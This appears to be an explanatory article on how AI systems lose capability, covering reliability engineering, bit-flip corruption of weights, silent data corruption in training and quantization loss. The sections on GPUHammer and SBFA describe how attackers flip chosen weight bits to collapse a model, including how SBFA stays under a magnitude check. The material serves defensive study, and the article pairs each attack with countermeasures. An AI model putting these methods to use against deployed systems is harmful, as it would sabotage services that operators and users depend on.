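# How AI Systems Lose Capability, and How Reliability Engineering Detects and Manages the Loss

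## What it means for an AI system to lose capability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system loses capability when it can no longer do something it once did, or does it less well. Degradation is the broader term for a fall in measured performance against an earlier baseline, whatever the cause. Most widely used AI systems rely on a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Performance can fall when hardware corrupts the weights, or when engineers compress them or overwrite them with further training. It can also fall while the weights stay the same, because a deployed model is only one part of a larger system.

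Reliability engineering, the study of how and when equipment fails, has dealt with comparable problems for much longer. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces the field's methods to nineteenth-century insurance companies, which needed them to price maritime and life policies. Much of the field's vocabulary applies to AI, though several terms need adjusting.

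### Where an answer comes from

A language model generates text one fragment at a time. For each fragment, a computer combines the input with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a score for every possible next fragment. Software picks one, appends it to the input and repeats. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so two servers that start with identical copies of the file continue to hold the same model.

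They may still produce different text. Computers keep each number to a limited precision and round after every step, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant figures, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. When two candidate fragments have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 15 models working as agents, with software that lets them take actions through tools. Each model ran each task five times, with the deliberate randomness in the choice of fragments turned off where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied. For the models with this randomness turned off, the paper points to rounding, the number of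 requests a server happens to process together, and the scheduling of operations on the chips.

Serving software loads the weights, groups incoming requests, picks the text fragments that form the answer and returns the text. A bug in any of these steps can spoil a sound model's answer. The context, which is all the text the model receives with a request, matters as much. It includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents found by a search. Changing one instruction can change the answer even when the weights stay the same.

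An AI system can also lose capability because of what surrounds the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as data, software, tools, memory and human oversight operating as a whole. In its example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. A technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, though no single component appears to have failed.

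### Four losses that look alike

A user sees only that results have got worse, and an invented example shows how little that reveals. A firm has 100 regular suppliers that each send one invoice a week, and a model sorts every invoice into a tax category. Over five weeks in spring, the model sorts every invoice from 90 suppliers correctly and every invoice from the other ten incorrectly. Over five weeks in autumn, it sorts every invoice correctly for only 59 suppliers.

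One possibility is erasure, where the capability is gone from the weights and the model would have to learn it again almost from scratch. The model now gets the same 41 suppliers wrong every week, and a short retraining run on a few dozen examples raises its accuracy only from 59% to 61%.

If the capability is only suppressed, the autumn scores look identical, but the same short training run on a few dozen examples brings accuracy back to 89%. That is too few examples to teach the model the tax rules from scratch, so its weights must still have encoded them.

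The model may also have become less reliable without losing capability. In that case, average accuracy per invoice is still 90%, but the errors now fall at random instead of on the same ten suppliers. The chance of five correct results in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so about 59 suppliers in 100 get through.

Finally, the task may have changed. The model gives the same answers as it did in spring, but the tax authority has since changed its categories, so those answers are now wrong for 31 suppliers whose invoices the model used to sort correctly.

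| What happened | Suppliers without an error | Accuracy per invoice, autumn rules | Accuracy per invoice, spring rules | Spring-rules accuracy after short retraining on those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 59 of 100 | 59% | 59% | 61% |
| Suppression | 59 of 100 | 59% | 59% | 89% |
| Lower reliability | 59 of 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Changed task | 59 of 100 | 59% | 90% | 90% |

The firm's headline figure is the same in every row of the table, but the remedies have little in common. Retraining on the spring rules would be right for suppression but would waste money if the rules have changed. In real cases, several losses can also occur together, and the line between suppression and erasure depends on how much retraining counts as "a little".

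Reliability deserves its own row as long as models make errors. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. The pattern of a model's errors matters a good deal. In spring the firm could have a clerk handle its ten problem suppliers, but in autumn it has no such list, even though average accuracy is the same.

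The same study includes a real example of a changed test. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, measured accuracy rose significantly for all the agents, although no agent had changed. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

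### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, words that are almost interchangeable in everyday language. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service.

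Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit of a weight in a server's memory. The flipped bit is a fault, and it stays dormant until a request uses that weight. The calculation then produces a wrong intermediate value, which is an error. If the same fragment still scores highest, the user receives the usual answer and no failure has occurred. If the error changes the answer for the worse, the system has failed. If another program takes that answer as its input, the failure becomes a fault for that program and can cause new errors there. Many errors never cause a failure. As Avižienis and colleagues explain, redundancy may stop an error from spreading, or the system may overwrite the bad value before using it.

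Standards define "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error is a wrong state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The error therefore comes before the fault. The 2004 order, in which the fault comes first, suits AI systems better because some of their faults, such as a flipped bit, involve no human mistake.

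A system that loses some functions but keeps others has suffered a partial failure and runs in a degraded mode. Engineers call it graceful degradation when performance falls gradually and predictably under stress. For example, an invoice sorter that loses its supplier database degrades gracefully if it keeps sorting familiar invoices and passes the rest to a clerk instead of guessing.

### Reliability as a function of time

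Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, usually estimated by its average accuracy on a set of tasks. Reliability is defined over time, as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. NIST compares quality at the start of use to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture.

The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t without failing. It starts at 1 for a working unit and falls. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among the units that have survived until then. Over a very short interval dt, a fraction h(t)·dt of the survivors fails, so R(t) shrinks by that same fraction. Adding up the shrinkage over the whole period gives

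R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If the hazard rate is a constant h, this reduces to the exponential case:

R(t) = exp(−ht).

The mean time to failure, or MTTF, is then 1/h. With a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, which NIST uses as an example, the MTTF is 100 hours. The probability of lasting 100 hours is exp(−1), or about 37%, so most units fail before the mean. A minority that lasts much longer pulls the average up. With a constant hazard, a unit that has run for a year is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. Researchers have applied this model to AI agents on long tasks.

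Mean time to repair, or MTTR, is the average time needed to restore correct service after a failure. Together the two means give availability, the long-run share of time in which the system works:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A service can be highly available and still unreliable. One that fails once an hour on average and recovers in one second is available 99.97% of the time. Yet at a constant hazard rate, its chance of running a ten-hour job without interruption is exp(−10), less than one in 20,000. If any interruption ruins the job, the service is useless for it.

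Two cautions apply when using these formulas for AI. First, Avižienis and colleagues count the delivery of incorrect service as an outage, so a chatbot that promptly returns wrong answers is down by their definition, even if every server is running. Its repair time includes the days or weeks before anyone notices. Second, according to NIST, a hazard rate strictly describes items that fail once and leave service for good. AI systems are repairable, since operators patch, retrain and roll them back, so the proper quantity is the rate at which failures recur. NIST adds that a repair may leave a system as good as new, better or worse, which describes software updates well.

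### What a reliability claim has to state

Someone has to decide what to count before doing any of this arithmetic. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, the range of inputs, the tools, and the expected drift and hostile conditions.

The definition of failure is a choice, and for AI systems that choice is open to dispute. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) shows how the intended function widens with the type of system, from accurate predictions to factual and appropriate text, and then to safe planning and action. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer from invalid reasoning as a failure, and a refusal as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning lacks support. Such a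 definition needs a limit on refusals, or a system could look reliable by declining most of its work.

A performance percentage is meaningful only with respect to an operating envelope. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system claimed to detect a person on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. This means that the system will miss at most one person in a million in the expected operating environment, but the figure doesn't guarantee the same performance in a different environment.

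Pan and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. The function is driving on public roads, the envelope is California from December 2017 to November 2019, and a failure is any exit from autonomous mode. Waymo's cars recorded 224 failures and Zoox's recorded 58, but Waymo had the lower rate per thousand miles, at 0.083 compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Counting failures without recording exposure, here the miles driven, would have ranked the companies in the wrong order. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of failure misses dangerous driving that no one interrupted.

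Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition can yet apply to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe steps, it may encounter web pages and instructions that its designers never listed, and its environment keeps changing. They therefore measure observable properties, such as consistency across repeated runs, and leave estimating the formal probability for later. Their objection is stronger for an agent with free use of the web, because nobody can write down its operating envelope, than for an invoice sorter, whose envelope a firm can write down in an afternoon.

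Evidence of a system's capability also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend that operators document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold.

### Why systems get worse when weights do not wear out

For many kinds of equipment, the failure rate plotted against age has the shape of a bathtub's cross-section. The rate starts high as defective units fail, stays low for most of the product's life, and rises at the end as materials wear out. A bearing, for example, wears out because each turn removes a little metal. A model's weights don't wear out with use. Running the model a billion times doesn't change its weight file, and an operator can check a copy against the original bit by bit.

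Yet deployed systems do get worse. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, complained that its work had declined. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the trouble began on March 4, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays. Willison (2026) highlights a March 26 change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter, but withdrew it four days later after finding that it hurt code quality.

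The models did not cause the problems, and the API was unaffected. But each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together the changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March and at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems.

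Software can also age as it runs. Avižienis and colleagues list memory leaks, corrupted data and accumulated rounding errors among the conditions that build up in a program until it slows or fails. Preventive maintenance can clear them before that happens. The weights are permanent as information, but the chips that store and multiply them are physically vulnerable to radiation and slow deterioration.

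## Hardware faults and attacks that corrupt weights

A computer stores each weight as a short row of bits, and a physical disturbance can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Cosmic rays, ageing circuits and a supply voltage set too low can cause these bit flips, and so can an attacker. Most flips in a large model have no noticeable effect, but a few can ruin it.

### One weight, one bit

Many models keep their weights in 16-bit floating point, or FP16. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction, and together they stand for

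value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024).

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses a weight of 0.5 to show how unequally bits affect a weight's value. The exponent bits of 0.5 are 01110, which is 14 in binary, and the fraction bits are all zero, so the value is 2⁻¹.

| Bit that flips | New pattern | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.500488 |
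| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit of an FP16 weight adds 16 to the exponent, so switching it on multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping it almost always makes a weight far too large.

Each layer of the model computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its input numbers, called activations. Suppose the corrupted weight multiplies an activation of 0.1. It should contribute 0.05 to the sum, but it now contributes about 3,277. Only one output is wrong at this point, but language models rescale the outputs between layers so that their root-mean-square size is 1. If the layer has 4,096 outputs with a typical size of 1, the bad output raises the root-mean-square size to about 51. Rescaling then shrinks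 the correct values to about 0.02 and leaves the bad one at 64. The next layer mixes the bad value into all of its own outputs.

If the activation were 2 instead of 0.1, the product would exceed 65,504, the largest finite number FP16 can hold, and become infinity. Arithmetic on infinities soon produces NaN ("not a number"), which turns every later result that depends on it into NaN.

A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the same contribution from 0.05 to 0.0500488. This change of less than 0.1% is no larger than the rounding error from storing weights in fewer bits.

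### Attacks that choose the bit

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of cells rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip bits that the reading program has no permission to change. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it for the first time in the memory of a separate graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They caused eight bit flips across four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000.

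They then used these flips to attack five well-known image-recognition models, each time changing the top exponent bit of a single FP16 weight. Accuracy fell below 1% on all five, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as some cloud services allow, and that error correction is off. They saw no bit flips on the two other GPUs they tested, an RTX 3080 and an A100. Testing many chips is expensive because GPU memory is soldered in place, and this experiment does not show how common vulnerable chips are.

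The obvious defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can find and repair a single flipped bit. It would have repaired every flip in the experiment, and NVIDIA recommended it after the researchers reported the problem in January 2025. On the A6000 it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows models by up to 10%. Cloud providers let customers switch it off. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that it also misses errors that arise during computation or on unprotected links, and doesn't work against three or more flips at once.

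An operator could also scan for implausibly large values, since no uncorrupted weight is near 32,768. Guo and colleagues designed their attack to evade such a scan. It flips a bit only if the weight's new value stays within the range of the other weights in the same layer. If that range runs from −1 to 1, the attack can turn 0.5 into −0.5 but not into 32,768. Like most attacks of this kind, it ranks weights by how much changing each one would raise the loss, the error score that training reduces.

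Guo and colleagues tried it on seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They used MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones. With the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with more exponent bits than FP16, flipping one bit pushed every model's score below chance on both tests. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 77% to 0% on MMLU. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers. For each model, the search found between 8 and 53 bits, any one of which was enough to ruin its MMLU score. These are worst cases, because the attacker has a full copy of the weights and the paper reports the most damaging of three runs, each scored on only 100 questions.

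Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits how large a corrupted weight can become, since the format has only 256 levels. Even so, when the attack could change only the integer weights, a single bit flip caused collapse in 11 of 14 cases.

An attacker may not need the deployed model's weights. Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about images, around a language model that anyone can download. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose bits to flip in three public language models, then flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built on them, without searching again. They compared five ways of choosing bits and tested 64 bits from each, one at a time.

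The damage depended heavily on the method used to choose which bits to flip. With one method, each of the 64 flips chosen on Llama-2-7B cut the accuracy of the vision-language models built on it by at least half. With another, which uses no data to choose bits, none of the 64 cut accuracy by as much as a tenth. Models based on Gemma-2 held up best, with at most six damaging flips out of 64 under any method. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma-2 has fewer extreme activations, but they haven't tested this.

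The flips that halved the accuracy of the vision-language models mostly reduced Llama-2-7B's own accuracy by less than half. Much of that gap is probably due to the different test formats. Llama-2-7B scored 47% on a four-choice exam, so even falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative drop of only 47%. The questions about images were open-ended, so guessing would earn almost nothing. The results therefore show that the damage carries over to the vision-language models, but not that it grows.

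Wang and colleagues also found that many of the damaged models gave the same output, such as a line break, to most questions. Under one method, at least 14 of the 64 flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of the exam questions while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Those models would have passed a test that measured only accuracy. The study simulated all of these faults in software, so it does not show how often a real attacker could hit the chosen position.

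### Random flips and the limits of redundancy

A few random errors, such as bits flipped by cosmic rays, usually do little harm to a model with hundreds of millions or billions of weights. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often random bit flips do serious harm to OPT-125M, a small language model, with its main weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each of 500 trials, every bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Liu and Chen scored the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of text fragments the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The undamaged model scores about 25. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure. The worst trial reached 6,442.

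These trials flip far more bits than a stray cosmic ray would. At the same flip rate, each trial on the four larger models tested changed between about 859,000 and 15.7 million bits. Even so, three of the four failed in only 0.1% to 0.2% of 1,000 trials. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, failed in 3.4%, compared with 0.2% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

Liu and Chen then traced some of the collapses to their cause and found that a single bit could be enough. On Qwen2.5-7B, one flip alone raised perplexity from about 6 to 428,000. This allows a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. Suppose that every failure came from hitting at least one of K critical bits. The share of failed trials would then be

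1 − exp(−0.0003 × K) = 0.034,

which gives a K of about 115. The model's main weights take up some 52 billion bits, so one random flip would have about a one in 450 million chance of landing on a critical bit. An attacker who has searched the weights aims straight at one.

The critical bits are damaging because they belong to weights that multiply unusually large activations. An error in a weight changes the output by the size of the error times the activation it multiplies. In the layer of OPT-125M that Liu and Chen examined, one position in the list of activations regularly reached about 6, while its neighbours stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same flip therefore changes the output about 30 times as much at that position. In each of the three models where they verified a critical bit, the weight multiplied one of the most extreme 0.3% of activations in its layer. Large activations also explain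 how a flip can wreck an 8-bit model even though the weight itself stays within a modest range.

Engineers usually build in redundancy by adding spare parts that can each take over the whole job. A large model's redundancy comes instead from having many weights that individually matter so little that errors in them average out. A few weights lack this protection. Tests with random bit flips mainly measure the effect of errors in the many unimportant weights, so good results don't reliably predict how much damage the worst single flip could do.

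Rotating the weights is one way to remove the weak points. If X is the list of activations, W the table of weights and Q a rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

because QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The layer computes the same output as before, apart from rounding, but the rotation spreads each extreme activation over many positions. A pair of activations (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24), for instance. Spread over 4,096 positions, the 6 contributes only about 0.09 to each, so no single weight multiplies an extreme value.

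Liu and Chen saw no failures in 1,000 random trials on any of the four larger models when the weights were rotated. Reproducing the known one-bit failures in the rotated weights took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. On an NVIDIA H200, the method needs less than 0.6% more storage. It adds 5% to 14% to the time a model takes to read a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% to the time it takes to write each fragment. It protects only the main weight tables, not others, such as the weights used in rescaling. An older rotation, designed to make compression more accurate, worked about as well against random flips, so some operators may already have part of this protection.

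### Finding and silencing the damage

An operator with a clean copy of a corrupted model can reload it. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a way to locate the corruption without a clean copy. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running total passed up the stack. The method scales one block's contribution at a time up or down by 10% to 40% and measures the model's loss. Scaling a healthy block changes the loss only slightly. When a block is corrupted, increasing its contribution raises the loss sharply, and reducing its contribution lowers the loss.

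In each of two Llama models, researchers flipped one critical bit at a time in four different blocks. Their method for locating the corrupted block identified it in all eight cases, and they then set that block's contribution to zero. On the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the bit flip cut MMLU accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and zeroing the block raised it to 51%. The larger model fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. Finding the block took 256 passes through the model on a batch of test questions, though the researchers think 64 would be enough. The repaired model stays ten points or more below its original accuracy until a clean copy of the weights is available. Replacing the corrupted weights from a clean copy restored the full score every time.

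Karamat and colleagues argue that their method is useful even when a clean copy exists, because moving a very large model is slow and stored copies can be damaged too. This advantage is modest in a data centre with several verified copies, and greater on a field device that holds the only copy within reach. Silencing also depends on the damage being local. Liu and Chen tested an older defence that blanks out any group of weights that fails a check. It failed in every trial on all four models under their dense random flips, because it blanked out so many weights.

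### Silent data corruption in training

During training, the newest weights have no clean copy to restore because they have just been computed. In each step, a forward pass computes the model's predictions and their loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight, and the optimizer makes the change. If a chip makes an arithmetic error without reporting it, the wrong number goes into the weights. This is called silent data corruption, and it often comes from a manufacturing defect or wear. It may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

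Large training runs use so many chips that silent data corruption happens regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from two developers. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini. Meta's figure includes only corruption that someone noticed.

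Most research on the subject simulates faults. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 real machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data and did every calculation in the same order. Healthy machines gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference between the two machines' results had to come from corruption. The researchers then measured the corruption at three levels.

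To measure errors in single calculations, the researchers compared the machines' results after each part of each block and replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones, so that errors couldn't build up. Some faulty machines made no errors in this test. The worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, and wrong values could be off by a factor of more than 100. Errors came in bursts, and two machines had their worst burst in the first few steps.

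Errors were allowed to spread through the calculation for a whole training step, but the weights were corrected afterwards. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size, and on most machines it was below 2%.

In a longer experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch without correcting any errors. The loss on every faulty machine looked almost the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. The drift was similarly fast on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift. After a small disturbance, training follows a different path, and most such paths lead to an equally good model.

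Fine-tuning an existing model, Mistral-7B, on question-answering tasks mostly confirmed this. Models from faulty machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy one, and disagreed with it no more often than a model that had seen the training data in a different order. The exception was CosmosQA, a reading test on which the healthy machine's model scored 91% and the model from one faulty machine scored zero. That model's loss had jumped close to the end of training. Two other machines had similar jumps in the middle, but training had time to repair the damage, and both models reached about 90%.

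The measurements probably understate how often machines make errors, because checking every calculation slows a machine down, and a less busy machine makes fewer errors. One machine rarely made errors under the closest monitoring but produced a wrong gradient at every step under lighter monitoring.

### Why some errors fade and others persist

Researchers can't choose where real faults occur, so they need simulations to explain these differences. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into one type of calculation at a time in two small language models. They recorded the largest rise in loss during training and the rise remaining at the end.

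The two measures ranked the errors differently. The attention part of a block compares numbers called queries and keys to find which earlier fragments of the text are relevant to the current one, then collects information, called values, from the fragments that match. Errors in the values, or in the ordinary layers that follow attention, made the loss jump, but rescaling and later correct steps gradually removed most of the effect. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest rise at the end, because the model drew on the wrong fragments and the weight changes it learned from those fragments stayed. An operator who watches the loss for jumps would therefore miss the errors with the most lasting effect.

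In the backward pass, the location mattered less than the size of the numbers, for the same reason that flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 is so harmful. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their important exponent bits are 0. For example, flipping the fifth-lowest exponent bit of a BF16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, multiplies it by 65,536. If the software first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, then divides them by 2¹⁵ again before it changes the weights, that bit is already 1 when the flip happens. The same flip then divides the gradient by 65,536, which does little harm because it only leaves one gradient close to zero.

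Xia and colleagues add two checks to this scaling. They compute queries and keys twice and watch for sudden changes in the size of each block's output. Together, the scaling and checks slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. Under heavy fault injection, unprotected training failed completely, while protected training ended close to the fault-free result. When faults were sparse, the scaling alone gave most of the benefit. The models had about a billion weights or fewer, and faults were far more frequent than in a real data centre.

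These errors were brief, but a defective chip can repeat the same mistake for weeks. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuit design of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and recorded the error patterns that escaped its built-in protection. They replayed those patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity.

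In some of the other runs, loss spikes became too frequent for training to recover. Others settled at a worse loss without any alarm. In still others, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted, and this drift was not always harmless. Models from these runs, and from runs that had spiked and recovered, scored below the fault-free model on two language tests even though their perplexity was close to normal.

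The damage depended most on how often the defect occurred. Defects that corrupted up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on final perplexity, but those that corrupted 5% or more did damage. Faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones. The results for the smaller model show that the kind of failure depended on the number format.

| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
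|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its final perplexities varied least, even though its runs crashed most often. The right ranking depends on how harmful each kind of failure is. A crash wastes computing time, but the operator knows about it, while damage to a model whose run finishes may go unnoticed until after release.

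Averaging across machines also affects which errors last. When many GPUs train one model together, they average their gradients for each weight, so an error on one of 16 GPUs shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in these gradients did little harm, while errors earlier in the calculation spread before any averaging took place. Averaging doesn't shrink an infinite value, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe how one may erase a whole step's work on every machine. Training software commonly scales the gradient down when its overall size is too large. If that size is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, and the optimizer changes the weights using only its memory of earlier steps.

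### Recomputing a suspect step

Operators usually respond to corruption by stopping the run, looking for the faulty machine and going back to a saved copy, which can lose a lot of work. Altenbernd and colleagues propose repeating only the latest step. Their software tracks how much each step changes the weights and recomputes the step if that amount jumps suddenly. The two results should match if the chip is working properly, and will probably differ if an intermittent fault corrupted the first.

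The tests used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, with a fault about once every 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the faults set the models back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With recomputation, the final loss matched that of the fault-free runs at all three sizes, and detection added about 1% to training time.

The same detection method did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it on their own set of faults. It slowed training by 11% to 12%. Under sparse faults, about 60% of the final rise in loss remained. That is plausible because the method looks for sudden jumps, and errors in queries and keys cause few of them.

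Altenbernd and colleagues also switched their simulated fault off during each recomputation, so the second answer was always correct. A chip with a permanent defect could make the same mistake twice, and the comparison would then miss it. Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare group of machines repeat the work of a different group at each step and comparing the gradients. This would catch a permanent defect too, but the spare machines would have to run throughout. They had first tried a check that needs less computation, adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, but it didn't reliably detect the errors of their faulty machines.

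## Loss from storing weights at lower precision

Operators also change weights on purpose, to save memory and time. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization changes nearly all the weights slightly, unlike a bit flip, which can change a single weight enormously. An operator who keeps the original file can undo the loss at any time by switching back to it, but then gives up the savings.

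### Rounding to a grid

Most methods replace each weight w with a small integer, the code, and a step size s that many weights share, called the scale:

code = round(w / s)

reconstructed weight = s × code

Four bits allow 16 codes, from −8 to 7. Suppose the largest weight in a group that shares one scale is 0.7. If that weight gets the code 7, each step is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is then 3.4 steps from zero, which rounds to the code 3, so the weight is restored as 0.3.

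Now suppose one of the weights is 7.0. The step has to grow to 1.0 to reach it, and 0.34 rounds to zero.

| Largest weight | Step | Code for 0.34 | Reconstructed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

The outlier is stored exactly, but every weight smaller than 0.5 is rounded to zero. Engineers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale. In a group of 128, an outlier coarsens the grid only for the other 127 weights, and a 16-bit scale adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Without groups, 4-bit storage tends to fail. In *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025), all the methods tested did badly when one scale covered a whole table of weights. Smaller groups improve accuracy further, according to *GyRot* (2026), but need more scales.

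Another remedy is to store the outliers exactly. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme that does this for about 0.3% of weights. In *LegoLM* (2026), replacing every weight of Mistral-7B with one of eight shared values, which need not be evenly spaced, raised perplexity by 261,205%. Keeping exact the 1% of weights that fit those values worst cut the rise to 14%.

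The extreme activations that make some bit flips so harmful can reach 100 times the average size, which is why rounding activations is often harder than rounding weights.

### Where the loss begins

Storing weights at 8 bits usually loses little capability. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They found 8-bit floating point effectively lossless for weights and activations, while 8-bit integers lowered scores by 1% to 3% per task. Rounding only the weights, to 4-bit integers, did about as well. With 4-bit weights, the smallest model kept 96% of its score on the harder of two sets of academic tests, and the largest kept 99%. Earlier researchers had found that the largest model scored ten points lower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating point, but Kurtić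 and colleagues reduced that gap to 0.7 points through careful tuning.

The finding doesn't always hold for the cache of attention keys and values that a language model keeps for the text so far. In *SplitZip* (2026), storing the prompt's cache in 8-bit floating point cut Qwen3-32B's score on hard programming problems from 50.0% to 35.7%, but its score on a test with long documents fell by only 1.5 points.

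The further precision falls below 8 bits, the less reliably the number of bits predicts the damage. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 quantized versions of ten models, with only the weights rounded. It measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 65% to 55% leaves 30 of the 40 points above chance, or 75%. Most models held up at 4 bits and collapsed at 2. At 3 bits, the result depended heavily on the quantization method, as these figures for Llama-3-8B show.

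| Method | How it limits the damage | Kept at 4 bits | Kept at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | It doesn't | 92% | 39% |
| GPTQ | Adjusts other weights to offset rounding errors | 94% | 68% |
| AWQ | Rescales weights to protect the most important ones | 90% | 73% |
| SpQR | Keeps outliers at higher precision | 98% | 89% |

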